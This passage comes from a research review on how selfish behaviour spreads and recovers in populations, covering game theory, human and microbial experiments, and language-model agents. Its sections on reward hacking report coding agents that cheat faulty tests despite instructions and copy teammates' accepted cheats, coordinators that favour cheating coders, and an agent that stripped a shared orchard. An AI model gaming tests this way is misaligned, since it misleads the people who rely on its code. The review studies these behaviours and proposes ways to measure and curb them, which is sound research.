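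Some learning rules do not have the delay. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses a natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each score affects the probabilities, to derive a rule that matches the replicator equation. According to *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for learning in games, a practical benefit is that the rule does not weight its updates by the current policy.

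A population of learners can also behave differently from a single learner. In Hawk-Dove, a policy-gradient learner playing against itself settled on a mixture of the two actions. When Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 such learners, most drifted towards always playing hawk or always playing dove, and only the population average matched the mixture. An observer might take the learners for two types, though all had the same objective and learning rule.

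The learning rule can reverse the outcome. In a stag hunt, populations that started near even odds ended up hunting hares if they used the ordinary policy gradient, but hunting stags together if each agent accounted for how its partner was about to learn. In the replicator equation, the payoffs and the starting mix alone would determine the outcome.

### Learning from past results

Language-model agents can learn without changes to their weights, because a record of earlier results in the prompt affects what they do next. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such experience can undo training. Their agents solved maths problems either by running code, which subtracted 0.7 from the reward, or by unaided reasoning, which subtracted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Han and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B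 to use code, one on pairs of better and worse responses and the other by reinforcement learning. They then measured performance on 157 hard problems, with and without five easy problems first.

| Model | Code use, no easy problems | Code use, after five | Accuracy, no easy problems | Accuracy, after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
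| Qwen3-4B, response pairs | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Unaided reasoning had worked on the easy problems, so the agents used it more on the hard ones too. The extra training did little to prevent this, and the version trained by reinforcement learning ended up using code least.

Han and colleagues call this drift self-interested, but the agents had no partners to exploit and may have earned less because of it. At the stated rewards, the reinforcement-trained model's average return on hard problems would fall from about 2.5 to 2.0. However, an example prompt offers only 1.2 for a correct answer to a hard problem, and at that reward the return would rise slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26.

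In a second experiment, which did involve partners, eight agents running on Qwen3-8B chose in each of three rounds whether to invest their money in a shared pool. If enough of them invested, the investment paid 20%. Otherwise the investors lost 20% and the rest lost nothing. Han and colleagues call investing "collusion" and trained some of the agents to avoid it. When success required four investors, 77% of the untrained agents invested at first, compared with 57% and 36% of the agents given the two kinds of training.

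All the agents could see what the others had chosen and how it had turned out. When success required only two or four investors, investment rose from round to round. In one group of trained agents, the number of investors went from five to seven to eight. When success required six or eight investors, early failures drove investment down, often almost to zero. Larger rewards mattered mainly in borderline cases.

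Shared experience can therefore override training and tip a group either way. But investing in a pool that benefits the group is more like cooperating in a stag hunt than free-riding, so the behavior that spread in the successful groups looks more like cooperation than selfishness.

Han and colleagues had eight agents bargain over a number, such as a noise limit. They told some agents to push it up and the others to push it down. Agents were more likely to go against their instructions when the split was one against seven than when the sides were nearly equal. So an agent's behaviour can shift towards the majority's while its assigned goal stays the same.

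### Copying an accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on clearer misconduct, mostly with agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. They were instructed not to cheat the tests and to report any task they could not complete. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

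When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

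Cheating could also start without an existing cheater to learn from. When told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that instruction, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents. One planted agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code, leaving 191 that could change. Each saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. Cheating among the 191 rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later, while the number of planted cheaters stayed at one. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

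Copying cannot account for all of the cheating. In the first round, about 21 agents per network cheated, although only about six could see the planted cheater's code. A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail also leads agents to cheat, since 14% cheated after seeing six such failures and none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the problem, as none of the 3,055 submissions from networks working on a different problem contained a cheat.

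Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, give a condition for a rare cheat to spread. Suppose each agent sees $k$ earlier submissions that passed the tests. Let $\theta$ be the probability that it cheats when exactly one of them contains a cheat, and $u$ the probability that its code passes when none does. The cheat becomes more common if

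$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. With $k=5$ and $\theta=0.1$, for example, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.25 for agents that solve 40% of their problems honestly but 0.83 for agents that solve 60%. More capable agents dilute the cheat with honest solutions.

This resembles the condition for a rare selfish type to invade, but no agent has to be replaced. In some of Hu and colleagues' experiments with hard problems, agents that had not been trained to cheat kept passing the cheat along after the original cheater had left.

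### Cheating a grader and exploiting partners

Cheating a grader differs from free-riding, which leaves everyone worse off when everyone does it. In Vaid's experiments, every submission passes if all the agents cheat, and none passes if they are all honest. The harm from cheating falls on whoever relies on the code, not on the agents.

In the donation game, defection also becomes less rewarding as it spreads, because each new defector leaves less for the others to take. The reward for cheating on a faulty test, by contrast, stays the same however common cheating becomes.

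Selection and learning can reinforce each other when agents compete for work. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign each task to one of four coders, partly based on how often their earlier code had passed. Several coordinators chose a cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model in its place. A cheater that is chosen more often takes work from honest coders and also produces more code for them to copy.

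Vaid's results are strong evidence that misconduct can spread while types stay fixed, but weaker evidence that free-riding would spread the same way. The Claude agent that stopped leaving apples to regrow in a shared orchard is a closer example of free-riding, though it was only one agent.

### What stops the spread

Defection can stop spreading if enough agents refuse to defect first. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) followed 94 people who played up to 400 games over 20 weekdays in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each game lasted ten rounds, and players were paired with a new anonymous partner for each game. In each round, both players got 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the partner got 1.

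A player can defect in the last round without fear of retaliation. If both players expect this, each gains by defecting a round earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to the first round. In the experiment, players did defect earlier and earlier for about a week, but then the trend stopped. Overall cooperation stayed above 84%. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the roughly 40% of players who almost never defected first, whom they call resilient cooperators.

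The payoffs show why a minority can be enough. Suppose a share $a$ of the population cooperates until its partner defects, and everyone else defects from the first round. A player who does the same as the defectors earns 34 from a resilient cooperator and 30 from anyone else. By waiting until the last round to defect, the player would earn 52 and 28 instead. Waiting is better when

$$52a+28(1-a) > 34a+30(1-a),$$

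which means when $a$ exceeds 10%. Mao and colleagues also found a critical share of about 10% in simulations of players who learn from their past opponents. With 40% resilient cooperators, defection cannot creep back very far. If all the others defect from round 7, a player earns an average of 44.8 by waiting until round 10, but only 44 by moving to round 6.

Resilient cooperators stop defection from spreading through learning, but not through replacement. From the second day, they earned less than the other players. For example, if 40% of players are resilient cooperators and the rest defect from round 9, the resilient cooperators average 46.4 per game and the others 47.6. If players copied the top earners, the resilient share would gradually shrink, and once it fell below 10%, universal defection would become stable.

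Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, ran a similar test with groups of five language-model agents. They prompted none, two or all five agents to act as resilient cooperators, and the others to maximise their own score. Every pair played ten rounds per episode, and agents saw anonymous records of earlier episodes. The table shows changes in cooperation in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary agents: two resilient agents instead of none | Resilient agents: mixed group instead of all-resilient |
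|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | +11.8 | −19.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +0.9 | −12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −11.5 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −8.9 | −23.5 |

The first three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On average, resilient cooperators raised the cooperation of ordinary agents by 9 points in these models but lowered it by 10 in the other two. The resilient agents also cooperated less in mixed groups than among themselves. Jung and colleagues tested no share between 0 and 40%, so they could not locate a critical mass.

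The prompt may have made the resilient agents too forgiving. Its instructions were to answer a defection mildly, for example by defecting for one round, and then return to cooperation. In this game, a lone defector gets 5, and each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation or 1 for mutual defection. An agent that always defects against a partner that retaliates for only one round would alternate between 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as steady cooperation. Mao and colleagues' simulated cooperators never forgave a defection within a game, so they deterred defection more strongly.

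Warnings can also reduce cheating. When one of six teammates had cheated in Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one honest agent gave a warning, and 2 did after two honest agents gave one. In the networks, cheating after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

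The critical mass depends on which behaviour is replacing which. For one DeepSeek model, Flint, Aiello and colleagues calculated in *Indirect tipping* (2026) that a committed minority of 3% could shift a population from one naming convention to another, while reversing the change would take more than 63%.

### Measuring replacement and learning separately

To tell replacement from learning in a live population, an operator could log every action together with the version of the agent that took it, meaning its original weights and instructions. Let $q_i$ be the share of all actions taken by version $i$, and $d_i$ the fraction of those actions that are selfish. Between two dates, the overall rate of selfish conduct changes by

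$$\Delta x = \sum_i \bar d_i\,\Delta q_i + \sum_i \bar q_i\,\Delta d_i ,$$

where a bar marks the average of the two dates. The first sum is the part due to replacement, including changes in how much work each version receives. The second is the part due to agents changing their conduct.

For example, suppose selfish agents take 10% of actions at first and 20% later. They defect 90% of the time throughout. Prosocial agents take the remaining actions, and their defection rate rises from 10% to 30%. Defection rises from 18% to 42% of all actions. Replacement accounts for 7 percentage points of this 24-point rise, and learning accounts for 17.

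The calculation does not show whether agents learned from their own rewards or from each other. Knowing which agents saw misconduct does not settle this either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm in which misconduct seems to have spread through a message board, but the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. To tell the two explanations apart, an operator would have to choose at random which agents can see what others have done, then compare the two groups' later conduct.

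To find out whether the change is stored in agents' memory or their weights, an operator could restart some of them with their current weights and instructions but no memory or shared record. If their selfish conduct disappeared, they had learned it from their context. If it remained, the operator could restore their original weights and test them again, to see whether later training had caused it. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that moved on to a second problem within the same conversation had a cheating rate of 70% on it if the first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

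## Whether prosocial types return after a collapse

An operator can sometimes undo learned selfish behavior by restarting agents without their memory. Restarting does not help once selfish agents have replaced prosocial ones, because a restarted selfish agent is still selfish. Prosocial types then have to spread again from a small share of the population, or from zero.

### The share that restores cooperation

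Under bistability, selfish agents win if their share starts above the invasion threshold $s^*$, so prosocial agents win only if their share starts above $1-s^*$. In the worked example, the threshold is 40%, so cooperation returns only if more than 60% of the population is prosocial.

Reversing the cause of the collapse is therefore not enough to bring prosocial types back. Suppose 30 of 100 agents are selfish, which is below the threshold, and 20 more selfish agents join. The selfish share rises to 42%, and eventually all 120 agents are selfish. If the operator then removes 20 agents, the remaining 100 are still all selfish, and more than 60 of them would have to become prosocial for prosocial types to recover.

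The share of selfish agents at which a population collapses and the share of prosocial agents needed to restore it add up to 1, so a population that tolerates many selfish agents is also easy to restore. If the collapse threshold is 90% selfish agents, just over 10% prosocial agents are enough. If selfish agents earn more at every mixture, no share of prosocial agents is enough.

### When the resource does not regrow

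In the harvesting games, a stripped orchard never regrows. The resource in Willis, Zhao and colleagues' common-pool game does not regrow either once everyone has harvested it intensively. Prosocial and selfish agents then both earn nothing, whatever their shares of the population, so selection cannot favor either type. Even if an operator replaced every agent with a prosocial one, the total return would still be zero.

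Experiments can hide this kind of permanence because simulated orchards usually start each episode full. This reset gave Perolat and colleagues' agents the chance to recover after they had learned to strip their orchard.

Resources that last but need upkeep are an intermediate case. In *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas*, Brown and Taddei (2007) model goods that persist after agents produce them, so payoffs depend on past as well as present cooperation. They find that durability can shift the invasion threshold in a stag hunt.

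For example, suppose each cooperator adds 1 unit to a stock every round, half the old stock decays, and cooperating is advantageous only when the stock is at least 12. Six cooperators can maintain a stock of 12. If the stock has fallen to zero, six cooperators can bring it close to 12 but never reach it, while seven reach 12 in three rounds and eight in two. While the stock is below 12, cooperating is a disadvantage, so selection may reduce the number of cooperators before the stock recovers.

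### Conditional cooperators that have stopped cooperating

In the five-player game with hidden types, both types earn the same once the contributors have withdrawn, so selection does not remove conditional cooperators. Their share rises and falls by chance and could eventually become large enough to matter.

Chavalarias, in *Emergence of cooperation, selection of interactions and network formation*, describes a recovery among agents who play a prisoner's dilemma in which one moves first and the other responds. Both get $r$ if they cooperate and $p$ if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. As second movers, selfish agents always defect, altruists always cooperate and reciprocators copy the first mover.

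First movers keep an address book of partners that have cooperated with them. They sometimes pick a partner from it and otherwise meet someone at random. With random partners, reciprocators and selfish agents both cooperate only if there are enough reciprocators to make cooperation worthwhile. With $p=0.25$ and $r=0.75$, the threshold is one third of the population.

Below one third, and with no altruists present, everyone defects and the two types earn the same. Altruists cannot start the recovery on their own, because in a large population of selfish agents a rare altruist earns nothing from its encounters, while the others earn $p$ from each of theirs. But a reciprocator that has met an altruist adds the altruist to its address book and later returns to cooperate, which earns the altruist $r$ each time. Once there are enough reciprocators, these visits let altruists spread.

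Chavalarias simulated 1,000 agents, starting with 80% selfish agents, 19% reciprocators and 1% altruists. The population moved towards a mixture of all three types and kept circling it for 25,000 periods, or about 250 average lifetimes.

That simulation began with 19% reciprocators, so it skipped the slowest part. Chavalarias warns that neutral drift is very slow and unlikely to be enough by itself in large populations. If an agent's type doesn't affect its earnings, a single agent of that type has a $1/k$ chance of growing to $k$ agents before the type dies out. The chance of reaching 19% of the population is therefore 1 in 190 among 1,000 agents and 1 in 19,000 among 100,000. Fewer reciprocators may be enough, since Chavalarias's approximate payoff formulas imply that rare altruists earn more than selfish agents when about 2% of the population are reciprocators.

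The model favors altruists in one respect, because they lose nothing when exploited. An exploited altruist gets 0, and second movers can play any number of games per period. In the donation game, an altruist would lose $c$ in each such encounter. The drift also depends on conditional cooperators completely ceasing to cooperate. The reciprocators in the earlier group model contribute in every first round, so they earn less than selfish agents as long as they are rare.

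### A single prosocial newcomer

The prosocial type can also spread from a single agent past the threshold by chance. In a population of $N$, a newcomer whose type has no effect on its earnings takes over with probability $1/N$. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, define selection as favouring a takeover if its probability is higher than $1/N$.

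They find that, in large populations where payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, selection favours a single prosocial newcomer in a bistable game if prosocial agents need less than one third of the population to gain the advantage ($1-s^*<1/3$). This is equivalent to $A>2B$, which means the prosocial type's lead beside a prosocial partner must be more than twice the selfish type's lead beside a selfish one.

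Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explain where the third comes from. An invasion attempt starts with one newcomer and ends when its type has died out or taken over. Most attempts fail early, so the population spends more time at small numbers of newcomers than at large ones. Counting only the steps at which one type replaces the other, the time spent at a given mixture is proportional to the share of the established type. If $x$ is the share of newcomers, their average share among an agent's partners is therefore

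$$\frac{\int_0^1 x(1-x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 (1-x)\,dx}=\frac{1/6}{1/2}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

During an invasion attempt, both types meet the established type twice as often as the new one. Selection therefore favours the new type if it would earn more than the established type when it makes up a third of the population.

Nowak and colleagues apply the rule to tit-for-tat players among agents that always defect. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. In a large population, selection favours a single tit-for-tat player if games last more than three rounds on average. In a population of four, games must last more than 6.75 rounds on average.

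The newcomer is favoured only slightly. With ten rounds, a population of 50 and a selection strength $w$ of 0.001, its chance of taking over is about 2.2%, compared with 2% for a neutral one. Nearly 98% of such newcomers disappear, so this kind of recovery needs a steady supply of them.

By the same rule, selection favours selfish newcomers in a prosocial population if $s^*$ is below one third. If $s^*$ is between one third and two thirds, as in the example with a threshold of 40%, selection works against a takeover by either type.

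Population size also matters. According to Nowak and colleagues, helping a competitor is a significant disadvantage in a very small population, and the chance of a takeover falls to zero in a very large one if selection stays equally strong. Ohtsuki and colleagues add that stronger selection requires a share lower than one third. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold when population size varies, as it often would during a collapse.

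In larger groups, payoffs may not change linearly with the mix of types, so the one-third figure no longer applies, but the same weighting of mixtures still does. For example, the reciprocators described earlier, with 20 rounds and a multiplier of 1.5, must make up 40% of the population to gain the advantage in groups of four. Weak selection still favours a lone reciprocator in groups of this size, because reciprocators gain more when they are common than they lose when they are rare. Weak selection no longer favours a lone reciprocator in groups of five or more.

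### Leaving the game

Agents may be able to leave a failed group. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) studies a public goods game in which participation is voluntary. Agents that stay out get a fixed income, which is higher than the return when everyone free-rides but lower than the return when everyone contributes.

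When free-riding is common, agents do better by staying out of the game, so they leave and groups shrink. A contributor gets back more of what it gives in a smaller group. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, a guide to the model, explains that contributing becomes the better choice once the typical group size falls below the multiplier applied to contributions. Contributors then spread, which makes the game attractive again. Groups grow, free-riding becomes the better choice again, and the cycle repeats.

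The table shows the effect when each game has five invited agents, contributions of 1 and a multiplier of 3. An agent that is the only participant gets the fixed income.

| Share staying out | Average size of a participant's group | Contributor's lead over a free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.40 |
| 25% | 4 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 3 | +0.04 |
| 75% | 2 | +0.20 |

With a multiplier below 2, contributing would lower an agent's own payoff even in a pair, so this route would not work. Otherwise, it works even when agents are anonymous, because nobody has to identify the free-riders.

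Cooperation returns in this model but does not last, and over time agents do no better than if they had all stayed out. The share of agents staying out is the same at the end of each cycle as at the start. Under the replicator equation, this is possible only if the population's average return over the cycle equals the fixed income from staying out.

According to EvoLudo, Semmann and colleagues confirmed the oscillations experimentally in 2003. In a shared orchard or river, agents could use this route only if they had another way to earn reward.

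### Falling numbers

Groups can also shrink because agents die. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli modelled this in 2006 with a public goods game in which low returns reduce the population. Some places in each group then stay empty, which has the same effect as members staying out. If the remaining groups are small enough, contributors earn more than free-riders, and the population can recover. But a population that becomes too sparse dies out, because its members rarely find anyone to cooperate with.

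In the prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator gets nothing back from its own contribution, a small population is not enough for cooperators to return. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Zhang and Hui, 2011) finds that high mortality can help cooperators invade, but only if they meet each other more often than they would by chance.

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, measured the boundary between recovery and extinction in yeast. Cooperator cells make an enzyme that breaks down sucrose into sugars that all the cells can use. The producer keeps about 1% of these sugars, and the rest drift away to other cells. Cheater cells lack the gene for the enzyme. When cells are scarce, the 1% lets cooperators grow faster than cheaters. When cells are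 plentiful, all the cells have access to sugar, and cheaters grow faster because they don't spend resources making the enzyme.

The researchers followed 60 cultures with different densities and shares of cooperators, diluting each one 667-fold every day for five days. Cultures on one side of a boundary spiralled towards a stable mixture with about 9% cooperators. Those on the other side died out, even as their share of cooperators rose. A rising prosocial share therefore doesn't prove that a population is recovering.

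In normal conditions, the stable mixture of cooperators and cheaters was only about 3% less dense than a culture of cooperators alone, but it was much closer to the boundary. When Sanchez and Gore diluted cultures 32,000-fold for one day, all six pure cooperator cultures recovered and all six mixed ones died out. They estimated that cheaters made populations about five times less resilient.

The speed of a change also mattered. Only one of six mixed cultures survived a sudden and lasting increase in daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, but all six survived when the same increase came in two steps.

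A deep collapse can even help cooperators if the survivors split into small groups. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments with bacteria in which cooperators produced a molecule that let cells survive an antibiotic. The researchers started with 20% cooperators, exposed the bacteria to a medium or strong dose, and then tested what would happen if the survivors were divided among many small wells.

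The strong dose left fewer cells, so more wells contained only cooperators. If 20% of cells are cooperators, a well with one founding cell has a 20% chance of being all-cooperator, while a well with ten has a chance of about one in ten million. All-cooperator wells survived the next dose much better than all-cheater ones. After the researchers pooled the wells, cooperators typically made up a larger share of the population, which had grown back. The result depends on this regrouping, which the researchers did themselves.

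For artificial agents, this route requires that low earners disappear and leave their places empty. If an operator immediately fills each place with a copy of a successful agent, the population stays at a constant size, as in the Moran process, and this route is unavailable.

### Learners that differ in speed

Cooperation can return without any change of types if selfish agents relearn it. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, published in October 2026, every agent is selfish and plays a repeated donation game with all the others. An agent's strategy consists of its probability of cooperating after its partner has cooperated (reciprocity) and its probability of cooperating after its partner has defected (forgiveness). At each learning step, every agent changes both probabilities in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest.

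As in McAvoy and colleagues' experiments, a player gains by cooperating only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than $c/b$, which was one half in the main simulations.

The 2,500 agents started with random strategies, and at first they became less forgiving and less reciprocal. When all of them learned at the same rate, reciprocity fell too far and they ended up always defecting. Another population had the same average rate, but individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39. By the time the slow learners had changed much, most of the others were already defecting. Against defectors, an agent gains a lot by giving up forgiveness but almost nothing by giving up reciprocity, so slow learners that had started out highly reciprocal stayed that way. Their reciprocity made cooperation profitable again for the rest, and the population approached generous tit-for-tat, in which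 agents almost always return cooperation and forgive about half of all defections.

The researchers then disturbed populations that had reached this state, shifting the strategies of a random fraction of agents by random amounts. They ran 500 simulations with varied learning rates and 500 with uniform ones. High reciprocity returned throughout the population in every simulation with varied rates, but did not return for any agent in any simulation with uniform rates.

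This shows recovery from a disturbance, but a population may not recover from a complete collapse. The researchers prove that if reciprocity is low enough once forgiveness has gone, the population ends in defection whatever the learning rates, because slow learners can only preserve reciprocity that already exists. For the same reason, a uniform population still ended in defection when the researchers gave it varied learning rates only after its forgiveness had collapsed.

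Even without varied rates, populations came to cooperate when agents made small random errors in learning, but isolated pairs did not. However, learning was unusually easy for these agents, because each had exact information about how changing its strategy would affect its payoff against the whole population.

Variety also helps when agents copy successful strategies instead of learning. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that frequent mutation keeps many strategies in a population, and cooperation can then be common even when its benefit barely exceeds its cost. In earlier models with rare mutation, the strategy win-stay lose-shift could maintain cooperation only if the benefit was more than twice the cost.

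### Success that raises the stakes

All these routes assume that a restored population plays the same game as before. Stewart and Plotkin's *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) lets the payoffs evolve along with the strategies. Its players repeat the donation game indefinitely, and mutations can raise the benefit $B$ of cooperating only by also raising its cost $C$. The main simulations use $B=1.25C+1.75$ and start at $B=3$ and $C=1$.

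While most players cooperate, selection favours higher stakes, because they increase the return to mutual cooperation, $B-C$. But as the stakes rise, the ratio $B/C$ falls, which makes defection more tempting. In the simulations, cooperation first dominated and then collapsed. The population's average return often fell too, even though players could have earned more than ever by cooperating.

The table shows this process, calculated with Stewart and Plotkin's formulas. The third column shows the proportion of strategies that resist every possible invader among those that cooperate with their own kind, and the fourth shows the same proportion among those that defect against their own kind. The last column shows the share of tit-for-tat players needed to displace constant defectors in a ten-round game.

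| Cost and benefit | Return to mutual cooperation | Cooperative strategies that resist invasion | Defecting strategies that resist invasion | Share needed to restore cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 71% | 13% | 6% |
| 5 and 8 | 3 | 26% | 27% | 19% |
| 20 and 26.75 | 6.75 | 14% | 34% | 33% |

Higher stakes therefore make a collapse more likely and harder to reverse. *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014), a news article about the work, quotes Stewart as saying that in a sense "the cooperators are paving the way for their own demise." At a cost of 20, a lone tit-for-tat player only just meets the one-third rule. Selfish learners would also need more reciprocal partners before cooperation was worthwhile, since $C/B$ rises from 0.33 to 0.75.

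The result depends on how costs and benefits are linked. Cooperation remained stable when mutations raised the benefit without changing the cost. It became more common when costs rose faster than benefits, although the reward for cooperating then fell.

In another version, exploited cooperators could evolve to recover part of the benefit they had provided. Cooperation collapsed as before, but then partly returned because the game changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a snowdrift game. Most populations came to consist of players that took turns cooperating.

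### Evidence from learning agents

Only the route through varied learning speeds has been tested directly on agents that learn, and those agents were simple mathematical learners, not neural networks or language models.

| Route | Where it has been shown |
|---|---|
| Drift of conditional cooperators | Mathematical models and simulations with fixed types |
| Lone newcomer under weak selection | Mathematical models |
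| Opting out | Mathematical models and experiments with people |
| Falling numbers | Mathematical models, yeast and bacteria |
| Varied learning speeds | Simulated selfish learners |

Some earlier results suggest that prosocial learners could come back from a low share of the population. McAvoy and colleagues calculated that fairness-minded learners would spread from a share of 0.001, and aggressive strategies lost their initial majority in some populations of language-model strategies. But a lone benevolent agent earned much less than the deceptive agents it shared a river with. None of these studies tested whether a prosocial population could be restored after it had collapsed.

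A direct test could use a river or orchard game in which agents learn throughout. Researchers would start with an all-prosocial group and replace one agent at a time with a selfish learner, waiting for returns to settle after each change. Once the group's total return had collapsed, they would reverse the replacements one by one. If returns dropped at the fifth selfish agent but recovered only when two were left, they would depend on the group's history as well as its current mix.

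The researchers should run the test once with a resource that resets every episode and once with a resource that carries over between episodes. If recovery is delayed in the first version, the cause must be what the agents learned. Any further delay in the second version would point to damage to the resource.
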